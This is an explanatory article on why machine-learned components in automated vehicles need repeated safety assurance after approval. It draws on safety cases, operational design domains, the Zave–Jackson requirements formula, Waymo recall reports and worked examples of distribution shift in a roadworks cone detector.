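# Changing requirements and repeated safety checks for AI systems in operation

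## Why one approval is not enough for a learned system

A learned system is a technical system with at least one part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is the software that recognises pedestrians in an automated car's camera images. Engineers give a model many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels well enough. Where a mistake could injure someone, the manufacturer has to show that the system is safe before putting it into use, and in many fields a public authority has to agree. Much of the evidence comes from tests, which rest on assumptions about the roads, objects and people that the system will meet. Those roads, objects and people keep changing after the approval, while the trained model stays the same.

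Engineers therefore need ways to notice such changes, decide whether a system may keep running, and renew the safety evidence after an update. People who work on automated driving have described this problem clearly, and vehicle regulators have begun to include some of these measures in their rules.

### Approval before use

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's legal briefing *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules take two legal forms. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and each of them recognises the others' approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a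 non-binding template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, and each decides whether and how to turn it into domestic law.

Both texts rely heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer uses the safety case in the draft template to show that it has defined its safety objectives, identified and mitigated the hazards, and validated the system sufficiently for the intended scope. A safety claim is a single statement within the argument that evidence has to support, such as "The car detects a stationary vehicle in its lane early enough to stop."

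Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). In-service monitoring is the duty to watch and report a system's safety after approval. Sidley explains that the draft template requires manufacturers to have processes for monitoring their systems in operation, investigating safety-relevant occurrences and reporting them to the authorities, and to update their account of the hazards with what they learn. The drafters, then, did not expect the evidence available at approval to settle whether a system is safe.

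A safety case holds only for a certain context, which engineers in automated driving call the operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the ODD roughly as the conditions in which a manufacturer has designed a driving feature to operate. These conditions commonly include road types, weather and speeds. Under a proposal for the same guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer expanding into a new area may not need to modify the ODD if the area falls within it and the manufacturer has considered the area's conditions. The manufacturer has to amend the safety case if traffic laws or road behaviour there differ from those the system has demonstrably coped with. Laws and road behaviour also change over the years in places where the cars already drive. The proposal concerns geography, but by the same reasoning the old demonstration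 would not cover those changes.

### What is different about a learned part

The requirements people set for a system are conditions that must be true in the world when it is in use, for instance that the risk to pedestrians stays below a stated limit. Engineers build the system to a specification, which describes how it must behave for the requirements to hold, given certain facts about the world.

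In conventional software, a programmer turns the specification into written instructions, which a reviewer can read and check for unstated assumptions. A learned component gives the reviewer much less to read. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the usual process. Engineers first derive the component's requirements. They then assemble training and validation datasets "sufficient to encode the requirements", train the model, and give it to independent testers, whose results become evidence in the safety argument. If the model fails, the team gathers more data or redefines the component's requirements. The examples in the datasets therefore specify much of the behavior that written rules would specify in conventional software.

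Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) survey research, standards and law in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. They write that a system's architecture and training data contain assumptions, and that its test data contain assumptions about where it may operate. A good test score is therefore evidence about the kinds of scene in the test set. If something appears on the road that the test set lacks, the score is no evidence of how the system will handle it.

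The safety evidence for an unchanged model may stop fitting the world, but updating the model creates another problem. Further training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and Ullrich and colleagues argue that this makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They make the point about general-purpose models that developers adapt to a particular task, but it applies equally to an approved model that a manufacturer trains further, because the evidence describes the model as it was before retraining, which is no longer the one in the car.

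The original evidence may not have been very strong either. Burton and Herd (2023) reported significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for complex learned functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can foresee every event. The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every component works but the function itself falls short. It calls the situations that expose such a shortfall "triggering conditions". Engineers search for these conditions, handle those they find, and argue that the chance of meeting the remaining unknown ones is acceptably low. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, a white paper on the assurance and regulation of automated driving, object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for "acceptably low". If new objects and new behaviour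 keep appearing, the number of unknown conditions can also grow after the engineers have made their estimate.

Burton and McDermid count among the uncertainties affecting a safety argument whether it will remain valid as the system, its environment, and society's expectations about how much remaining risk is tolerable change. A shift in those expectations can undo an approval even if neither the car nor the road changes.

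### The argument from a changing world

Ullrich and colleagues argue for repeated approval in their survey, in response to Burton and McDermid. Both groups call for robust and resilient systems, but Ullrich and colleagues object to adaptive online learning, in which a deployed system changes its own parameters while in use, because the safety of each car would then depend on how its owner used it.

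According to the survey, the requirements on an AI system will change over time because the real world changes. Someone must therefore collect data continuously, and regularly check and renew the system's admissibility. This work takes a lot of computing power and memory, so the survey favours regular offline learning and updates, in which developers train a new version away from the road before releasing it. It compares this routine to the periodic technical inspection of cars in Germany, and suggests that the same principle could apply in other fields where AI systems need ongoing assurance.

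This proposal takes up a few sentences in the discussion part of a long survey. It gives no interval between checks, no list of data to collect and no threshold for failing a system, and it does not name the body that should do the checking. The survey's later section on open questions is more cautious, stating that regular updates and releases "may be necessary" because environments change rapidly.

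A change in the world does not necessarily change a requirement. An authority may want exactly the same protection for road workers as before, while the specification and the model trained to satisfy it no longer provide that protection. In other cases the requirement does change, for instance when a legislature lowers the accident rate it will accept. Either way, one approval is not enough, because the old evidence is no longer sufficient to determine whether the system is safe enough.

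Repeated safety checks are like vehicle inspections in that approval has to be earned again on a regular date. But a vehicle inspector mostly looks for wear and damage in one car. Trained software does not wear out in that way, and a new object that it cannot handle can cause every car running the same version to fail at once.

A more basic gap is that the survey doesn't define "admissibility". A workable definition is that a system is admissible if it may operate because current evidence shows that it meets current requirements. An old test report may not show this, because the requirements have changed or because the evidence concerns a model or road environment that no longer exists. An admissibility check then tests, continuously or at intervals, whether a system in use is still admissible. This definition is stricter than the rules that determine the legal status of many products, so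 a car with a valid approval certificate can still fail the check.

Elsewhere in their survey, Ullrich and colleagues describe a cycle of exploration, observation and mitigation for assumptions contained in data. If observation confirms the assumptions, nothing has to change. Otherwise, developers can narrow the system's scope until the assumptions hold again or alter the system to cope with the new conditions. The right choice depends on the application. For safety-critical systems, Ullrich and colleagues advise continuous monitoring.

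The same four engineers had already described this cycle more formally in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024). They start from the V-model, a standard picture of engineering in which one leg of the V descends from requirements to detailed design and the other climbs back through tests. Their version closes the V into a loop. Developers begin with the ODD, build and test the system, put it into operation and monitor it. When they find a deficiency, they refine the ODD and repeat the process. If monitoring reveals an unforeseen problem that has had or could have catastrophic consequences, the approval has to be withdrawn and the process starts again from the beginning with adapted requirements. They cite a similar case in practice, that of the American robotaxi company Cruise after one of its vehicles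 hit a pedestrian. They acknowledge that their model describes only a process and leaves the safety argument to whoever applies it.

The survey found that, as of 2024, iterative, data-driven processes were gaining ground in general AI standards but had not yet been adopted in the automotive sector. The monitoring duties in the 2026 UN texts are a partial step toward such processes.

### An invented example: the new roadworks marker

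Roadworks illustrate the problem well because their layout is temporary and the objects in them vary. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) lists automated vehicles in the United States that got stuck in concrete at a construction site, and others that failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. The paper attributes such difficulties partly to rare situations and partly to continuous change in the open world, and calls for continuous checks on whether datasets are complete. In a July 2026 notice summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the American road safety regulator NHTSA included work zone operations among the possible chapters of new guidance on automated driving.

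In an invented example, a manufacturer obtains approval for a function that drives a car on motorways, including stretches with roadworks. The requirement is that the risk to road workers from cars entering closed lanes stays below a stated limit. The specification tells engineers to make the car detect construction cones and leave the lane that they close off. This specification serves the requirement because road crews on these motorways close lanes with cones. The training and test pictures contain thousands of cones, and the detector performs well on them. After the approval, the road authority introduces a slim upright panel, and crews start to use it instead of cones. The datasets contain no pictures of this panel. The car and the requirement have not changed since the approval, but the fact that linked the specification to the requirement no longer holds.

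The cycle starts with the change itself, followed by observation. The cars send back recordings of late braking near roadworks, which are field data because they were made while the system was in real use, or someone at the manufacturer reads the authority's notice about the panels. The manufacturer checks the safety claim that the car recognises closed lanes in time, using pictures of the panels, and finds that the detector misses too many of them. The function is no longer admissible on stretches with roadworks, so the manufacturer temporarily removes those stretches from the ODD. It adds labelled pictures of the panels to the datasets, trains a new version offline, and tests that version on cones as well as panels, because the additional training may have made it worse at detecting cones. It then renews the claim, with the new test results as evidence and an assumption that mentions both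 kinds of marker. After the authority has given any approval required by law, the manufacturer releases the new version to the whole fleet and returns the stretches with roadworks to the ODD.

The check goes faster if the manufacturer has kept its safety case well organized. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends connecting every system-level safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence remains valid. An engineer who hears about the panels could then look up which claims assume cones. The extended V-model of Ullrich and colleagues helps with the diagnosis because it separates the written description of the data a model needs from the dataset that developers produce. If the description mentioned panels but the dataset lacked them, the team would only have to collect the missing pictures. In the invented case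 the description is itself out of date, so the team has to return to the specification before collecting data.

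## How a change in the world changes what a system must do

The roadworks example depended on the fact that road crews close lanes with cones. Nobody had built that fact into the car or written it into the requirement, but the approval failed once it stopped being true. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a short formula for such dependencies. The formula helps classify the changes that undo an approval and test the claim that requirements change at all.

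### Facts, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed the scheme over several years and published its mature form in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They separate the environment from the machine. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course handout that takes its definitions from the paper, describes the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine as the computer system that engineers will build and connect to it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements entirely in the environment. He describes a specification as a restricted form of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing more about the environment.

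The scheme uses K for knowledge about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and relates them like this:

K, S ⊢ R

The formula K, S ⊢ R means that K and S together entail R, so if every statement in K and S is true, R must be true as well. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches this to software students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. K contains only statements that are true whatever the machine does, and R describes how people want the world to be once the machine is running.

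In the roadworks example, R is the limit on the risk to road workers, S is the instruction to detect cones and leave the lane they close off, and K includes the fact that crews on these motorways mark every closed lane with cones. S has to refer to cones, which a camera can detect, because no sensor can detect that a lane is reserved for a road crew that night.

The new panels cause a problem because they make an old statement in K false. Adding a true statement to K would not cause one, since in ordinary logic an addition never destroys an entailment. The reasoning from K and S to R is as correct as it was at approval, so a reviewer who rereads only the reasoning will find no mistake. To find the false statement, someone has to compare K with the road.

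For a learned system, the statements usually contain numbers. In an invented example, a car meets 200 closed lanes per million kilometres and fails to recognise a share m of them, so it enters 200 × m closed lanes over that distance. If the authority uses these entries as a stand-in for the risk to workers and accepts at most one per million kilometres, the specification must require m to be at most 0.5%.

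Actual detectors miss more cones than that. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes an experimental construction zone assistant that runs in a driving simulator. In the test before deployment, its detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. That is about one miss in 23 cones, but the detector could miss a smaller share of closures, because each closure has a whole row of cones. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing five cones in a row would be less than two in ten million. But that assumption is doubtful, because fog, low sun or an unfamiliar marker can make the detector miss the entire row.

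### What breaks the entailment

The panels change K but not R. Suppose crews use panels at one closure in ten and the detector misses 30% of those closures. The car then enters 200 × (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 6.9 closed lanes per million kilometres, almost seven times the limit, although it recognises cones as well as before. S therefore has to mention panels. Quantities in K can also change without any new object on the road. If a repair programme doubles the number of closures to 400, the permitted share of misses falls to 0.25%.

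If a legislature halves the accepted number of entries, the result is the same 0.25%. The detector's developers face the same demand in both cases, but the company learns that roadworks have doubled by counting them and that the accepted risk has halved by reading the law. A new law can also add a different kind of condition, such as a speed limit for automated cars beside a closed lane. An authority may also stop regarding the old limit as reasonable if the state of the art improves, for example if other manufacturers' cars enter closed lanes a tenth as often.

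Some of these changes need no new specification. A car that misses only 0.1% of closures stays within its limit after either the doubling or the halving, but the manufacturer has to redo the calculation to know that.

Widening the ODD also changes what the system must do, because it changes K. K may contain only what is true throughout the conditions in which the car operates, so a larger ODD usually leaves less in it. Suppose the manufacturer extends its motorway function to city streets, where crews close lanes with barriers, a parked lorry or a worker holding a flag. K can no longer include the statement that every closed lane has cones, and S has to make up for the loss. This is also why operators often restrict a system first and repair it later. Taking the affected roads out of the ODD makes the statement true again, so it can return to K within hours and without any retraining.

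The system itself can also change K. Crews may notice that automated cars always leave a closed lane early and start to put out fewer cones. Other motorists may learn that these cars give way and cut in front of them near the roadworks. Engineers collected their facts about crews and motorists before the cars arrived, but the formula requires facts that hold whatever the machine does. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives more autonomous vehicles operating at once as a related example of an outside change that should prompt a review of the requirements. Such effects are difficult to test for before release because they may appear only after many cars have been on the road for months.

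### The requirements evolution problem

Software engineers met this difficulty long before automated cars. Ernst, Mylopoulos and Wang (2009), in *Requirements Evolution and What (Research) to Do about It*, wrote that business needs, government regulations and computing platforms keep changing, and that software has to evolve to survive. Ernst, Borgida and colleagues (2014) later defined the "requirements evolution problem" as the search for a specification that works again after the requirements or the domain assumptions have changed. Zave and Jackson's K holds the domain assumptions, and R holds the requirements. When these have become K′ and R′, the engineer looks for a new specification S′ such that K′, S′ ⊢ R′. The 2014 case study comes from the payment card industry, where businesses that handle card data must meet a security standard that its publisher revises from time to time.

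The definition treats a changed fact and a changed requirement as one problem, which suits the roadworks arithmetic. It also assumes that someone has noticed the change. Ernst, Borgida and Jureta complained in *Finding incremental solutions for evolving requirements* (2011) that most design research looks for a correct solution but ignores that it is often correct only in a particular, short-lived context. They looked for incremental solutions, which start from the existing system. In conventional software this can save a lot of work, since modules that the change does not touch can stay as they are. It saves less work with a trained detector. Changing "cones" to "cones or panels" is a small edit to S, but after retraining the manufacturer needs new evidence for cones as well as panels.

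Researchers disagree about whether a change that engineers foresaw counts as evolution. Earlier work reserved the word for unanticipated changes, but Souza and colleagues include foreseen ones, and they build systems that have instructions for changing their own requirements. In a modest version of this, a car that cannot tell whether a lane is closed could slow down and contact a human operator. This rule would cover panels that no engineer has seen, but only if the car detects its uncertainty, so it would not trigger when the detector reports an open lane with high confidence.

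*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) adds a reason for monitoring. How well a running system satisfies its requirements varies both because parts of it fail and because its environment changes. When performance falls, someone therefore has to find out which of the two has happened.

### Insufficient specification or insufficient performance

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any broken component, divides such shortfalls into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. In the notation above, a specification is insufficient if a machine could fulfil S perfectly and R would still fail, while performance is insufficient if the machine does not fulfil S. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing these hazards, illustrates the first with a specification that calls for inadequate braking in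 some scenario, and the second with an object detector that finds too few obstacles.

Burton and McDermid connect this division to two kinds of uncertainty. Specification uncertainty includes doubt about whether engineers have described the ODD completely enough to judge their training and test data. Technical uncertainty includes the system's unpredictable reactions to events it has not encountered before. They attribute much of the specification uncertainty to a "semantic gap", in which people's implicit and ambiguous intentions for a system are more varied than its explicit specification. For instance, a road authority may intend cars to stay out of any lane where people are working, while the engineers specified only lanes marked with cones.

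Whether the panels reveal an insufficient specification or poor performance depends on how the engineers worded S. If S is "detect cones", the car meets S and still drives into the closed lane, so the specification is insufficient. If S is "detect closed lanes", the car fails to meet S, so the problem is poor performance. The wider wording needs no amendment when the panels appear, but whoever collects the training pictures must then account for them. The two categories overlap for a learned component anyway, because much of its specification comes from its training examples.

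*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) treats insufficiencies in a learned model as weaknesses that certain conditions in the input expose. On that account, a change in the world can make a sufficient specification insufficient, as the panels did, or it can merely create the conditions that expose a weakness the model already had.

### Whether requirements really change

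Ullrich and colleagues argue for repeated approval because requirements change as the world does. The most important requirement arguably hardly changes, since ISO 21448 aims at the absence of unreasonable risk, and that phrase could remain in force for decades. The more specific requirements derived from it change more. An authority might derive "at most one entry into a closed lane per million kilometres" from "no unreasonable risk". Engineers might then derive "recognise 99.5% of closures" from that limit, and "find a cone at 150 metres in rain" from the recognition rate. Each derived requirement depends on additional facts about roads, crews and cameras, so more changes in the world can affect it than the requirement it came from.

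The objection is right about the wording at the top, but what counts as "unreasonable" can change. If R is "no unreasonable risk", the amount of risk that society tolerates is a fact about the world and belongs in K. If R is a figure, the same shift in public opinion changes R once the authority revises the figure. Both versions fit the formula equally well, and S may have to change in either case. The choice does affect how manufacturers learn of the change, because a legislature publishes a new figure but nobody notifies them when a familiar risk becomes unreasonable.

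So the claim holds for everything derived from the top-level requirement. It holds for the top-level requirement itself only in the sense that people may come to interpret it differently. This is enough for Ullrich and colleagues' argument, because engineers build and test against the derived statements.

### A changed world or an old gap

A system can fail on the road even if nothing has changed since its approval or release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* separates requirements that were wrong from the start, perhaps because someone misunderstood how people would use the system, from requirements that a later change in the environment has made outdated. To tell them apart, it helps to imagine how the system, as it was on the day of its approval or release, would have handled the scene in which it failed. If it would have failed then too, and the scene was already possible,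 the gap was there from the start. If the scene could not have occurred in the ODD at that time, the world has changed. If the original version would have coped but the current one does not, an update caused the failure.

Each cause calls for a different correction. A gap that existed at release suggests that testing before release was weak. If the world has changed, the company may need to improve how it monitors its surroundings. If an update caused the problem, it may need to improve how it tests new versions.

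Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recalls that can be sorted this way. American manufacturers report safety defects they find to the regulator, NHTSA, on a standard form. The forms are public and include dates and causes, but they are the company's own account.

The flood recall is the simplest case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Roads flooded long before Waymo released this software, so the gap already existed at release. Because the car detected the water, the specification of what to do next seems to have been insufficient, as in the braking example above. Waymo does not state a cause, however, and its planning software may instead have failed to carry out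 an adequate specification. On the same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads from the cars' operating scope. All 3,791 vehicles received this narrower scope while Waymo worked on a final remedy.

Another recall closely resembles the invented roadworks example. *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson) recounts that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what followed. In April 2026 a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and eight days later five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered lanes with active construction.

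The markers here, cones and closure signs, were old and familiar. The wider ODD most likely exposed the cars far more often to a situation they had never handled well enough, although Waymo's account does not rule out that a software update contributed. The company attributed the May events to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. These two explanations fall on either side of the ISO 21448 division, or close to it, and Waymo still named both after several weeks of analysis. The seven entries on one day also show that it is unsafe to assume that cars running the same software fail independently.

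Waymo began to install a remedy on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, based on the documents for a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. The new incidents show that it was premature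 to return to freeways on the claim that the cars now handled closed lanes. We cannot tell whether the first fix lowered the rate of entries without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after June.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall about manually directed traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Vehicles have always blocked officers from view at times, so if the software treated an instruction as over when it could no longer see the person giving it, K contained a statement that was never true.

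The school bus recall resulted from a software change, not from a new fact or requirement. American drivers must remain stopped while a school bus shows its flashing red lights or extends its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. As a result of the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on.

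By the test above, this update broke something, because Waymo states that the behaviour appeared only with that release. But the specification already contained two aims that could conflict, and the older prediction method had prevented the conflict. Burton and McDermid name competing objectives as one root of specification uncertainty, though they are thinking more of managers and regulators than of software. Before Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall, it also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. If a company judges its risk against human drivers, the numerical value of its requirement changes whenever human driving changes.

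The corrected software reached all affected cars by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether it had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update was complete. Waymo may have corrected the cause its engineers found but left others in place.

None of these recalls is a clear case of the world changing after approval, partly because manufacturers use the recall form to report defects. A company that adapts its software to a new road marker in time has no reason to file one. Recalls are therefore weak evidence of how often the world changes. They are better evidence that a safety claim can fail without any change in the world, because of an old gap, a wider ODD or an update. An operator would need to keep checking for these even if requirements never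 changed.

### Speed of change and who notices it

The school bus case also shows that a company can detect an event without understanding it, and that people outside the company can find a pattern with far less data. Waymo's field monitoring picked up a car passing a bus on September 22, 2025, but its engineers identified the behaviour only in October, when they analysed a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation the same month, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, later wrote to Waymo about a letter documenting 19 incidents in Austin, where the school district had kept count.

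The table extends this to the other kinds of change. Its speeds are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Kind of change | Example | Typical speed | Who is likely to learn of it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object or practice on the road | Panels replace cones | Overnight at one site, months or years across a country | Road authority and crews |
| More frequent exposure to a known situation | A repair programme doubles the number of lane closures | Weeks to months | Road authority, then the operator from its field data |
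| New law or numerical limit | The accepted number of closed-lane entries is halved | Months or years of notice, then a fixed date | Legislature or regulator |
| Lower tolerance of risk, or better state of the art | Competing cars enter closed lanes far less often | Years, or days after a serious accident | Public, courts and competitors |
| Wider ODD | Robotaxis begin to use freeways | A date that the operator chooses | Operator |
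| People adapt to the system | Crews put out fewer cones | Weeks to years | The people who share the road with it |
| Software update | Cars move off while a school bus is still stopped | Days to weeks, as the release spreads | Operator in principle, sometimes bystanders |
| Old gap, with no change at all | A car slows for flood water but drives on | Hidden until the first encounter | Operator or witnesses |

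## How a trained model loses accuracy when conditions change

In the roadworks example, the detector missed 30% of the closures that crews had marked with panels, although nobody had changed its software. A model's accuracy depends on the cases it receives as well as on the model, so accuracy can fall when only the cases change. Statisticians sort such changes into three standard kinds. Engineers can detect some of these changes from the inputs without knowing the right answers, but others do not change the inputs.

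### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera picture, and y the right answer for it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that x and y occur together in a certain place and period. The expected error of a model f is the probability that its answer is wrong:

error(f) = Σ P(x, y) · [f(x) ≠ y]

The sum runs over all pairs of input and answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. A test set is a sample from P(x, y), and the test result is an estimate of this sum. After a distribution shift the pairs come from a different distribution, P′(x, y), so the old estimate may no longer apply even though f is the same. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

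P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), a study of how models age, names each shift after the factor that changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, while the right answer for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. In label shift, the mix of right answers, P(y), changes, and in concept shift, P(y | x) changes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift in the same way, but also requires P(x | y) to stay the same in label shift.

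A simple invented model shows the difference. It looks at one roadside object at a time and labels it a closed-lane marker if it is orange. In the test data, half of the objects mark a closed lane. Of these, 90% are orange, as are 30% of the other objects. The model therefore misses 10% of the markers and wrongly flags 30% of the other objects, which gives an error rate of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 20%. Calculating by colour gives the same rate, since the model misclassifies 25% of the orange objects, which make up 60% of the total, and 12.5% of the rest.

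Suppose the cars move to a district where 78% of objects are orange, but an orange object marks a closed lane as often as before. This is covariate shift. The error for each colour stays the same and only the proportions of the colours change, so the total error becomes 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 22.25%.

A shift can improve a model's accuracy. Suppose instead that roadworks increase until 80% of the objects mark closed lanes, while markers and other objects look the same as before. Under this label shift, the error falls to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 14%, because the model is better at recognising markers than at ignoring other objects.

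Concept shift would occur if the road authority decided that some orange markers only warn of work on the verge. The objects would look the same as before, but only half of the orange ones would now close a lane, down from three quarters. The error would rise to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 35%.

### What unlabelled data can show

Cars can record objects continuously, but a person has to review a recording to determine whether the lane was closed. Until then the data are unlabelled, and engineers know only the new distribution of inputs, P′(x).

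Covariate shift changes that mix, raising the share of orange objects from 60% to 78%. If engineers know that P(y | x) has stayed the same, they can calculate the new error without any new labels. They weight each old test case by the ratio P′(x)/P(x), which is 1.3 for orange objects and 0.55 for the others. Label shift normally changes the mix of inputs too, because more markers mean more orange objects. If P(x | y) has stayed the same, engineers can find the new share of markers, π, by solving 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78, which gives 80%. They then weight the old cases by P′(y)/P(y).

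But the two shifts in the example produce the same unlabelled data, with 78% of the objects orange. An engineer who assumes covariate shift will report an error of 22%, another who assumes label shift will report 14%, and neither can tell from the recordings who is right. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary model, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine the new accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P′(y | x). Without such assumptions, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

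Pure concept shift is harder to detect because the input distribution P(x) does not change. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested this on 1.37 million loans from eleven years, using four indicators that need no labels and are computed from the loan features and the credit model's scores and confidence. When he artificially changed only the relation between features and repayment, all four indicators stayed the same in every period. This had to happen because none of them uses repayment outcomes. In practice, concept shift often comes with a visible change in the inputs, which can give a warning.

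The delay in getting labels determines how long such a shift can go unnoticed. Solozobov puts this delay at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. For a closed lane, the label is available once someone reviews the video, so the main limit is the cost of review. Testing before release does not help much here. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, a paper on driverless regional trains, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) count concept shift (which they call concept drift) among the problems that may arise only after deployment.

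The reweighting fails for the new roadworks panels, although they resemble covariate shift in that a new kind of input appears while the old kinds keep their meaning. The old data contain no panels, so P(x) is zero for them and the ratio P′(x)/P(x) is undefined. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that every new input was already possible under the old distribution. A manufacturer that wants to know how well its detector recognises panels has to label some pictures of them, and it can use tests that detect unfamiliar inputs to decide when to start.

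### The cone detector in numbers

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. In the simulator study by Herd and Heinemann, recall on cones was 95.66%. The other figures in the following illustration are invented. The same detector has a recall of 70% on the new panels, and the specification requires 93% over all markers. If s is the share of panels among the markers on the road, then

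recall(s) = (1 − s) × 95.66% + s × 70% = 95.66% − s × 25.66%

Overall recall falls below 93% once panels make up more than 2.66/25.66, or about 10%, of the markers. When they make up 30%, it is about 88%. The detector's weights do not change over this period, and its recall on cones stays the same.

The share of panels at which the detector stops meeting the requirement depends on its margin at approval, here 2.66 percentage points, and on how often it misses panels. With a recall of 90% on panels, it would meet the requirement until panels made up 47% of the markers. If it missed every panel, it would fail before they reached 3%. How many months this takes depends on how fast crews replace their equipment, which nobody can determine by examining the model.

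An average over all markers also hides where the misses occur. At a panel share of 10%, the detector still meets the 93% requirement, but its recall is 70% for workers behind a row of panels.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured a similar effect on real driving pictures. They trained a current object detector on a public dataset of 100,000 annotated images and sorted its results on the validation images by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people in the pictures, both overall and on clear days, but only 58% on rainy nights and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few to give a precise rate for fog, but enough to show that the overall rate does not predict it.

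These differences reduce accuracy whenever the mix of conditions changes. For example, if a fleet drives only on clear days and rainy nights, and the share of people it meets on rainy nights rises from 10% to 50%, its recall falls from about 64% to under 62%. That could happen every autumn and reverse every spring. Covariate shift causes this loss, but the model has not aged, and retraining it on the most recent months could make it worse for the next season.

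### When the system causes the shift

In all these cases the world changes independently of the model, but it can also change in response to the model. For example, road crews may put out fewer cones because automated cars always leave the lane early. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formulated the current theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

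Instead of one fixed distribution, they use a function D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. In ordinary training, the distribution stays the same while developers look for the best θ. Here, each candidate θ has a different distribution, and developers usually do not know D.

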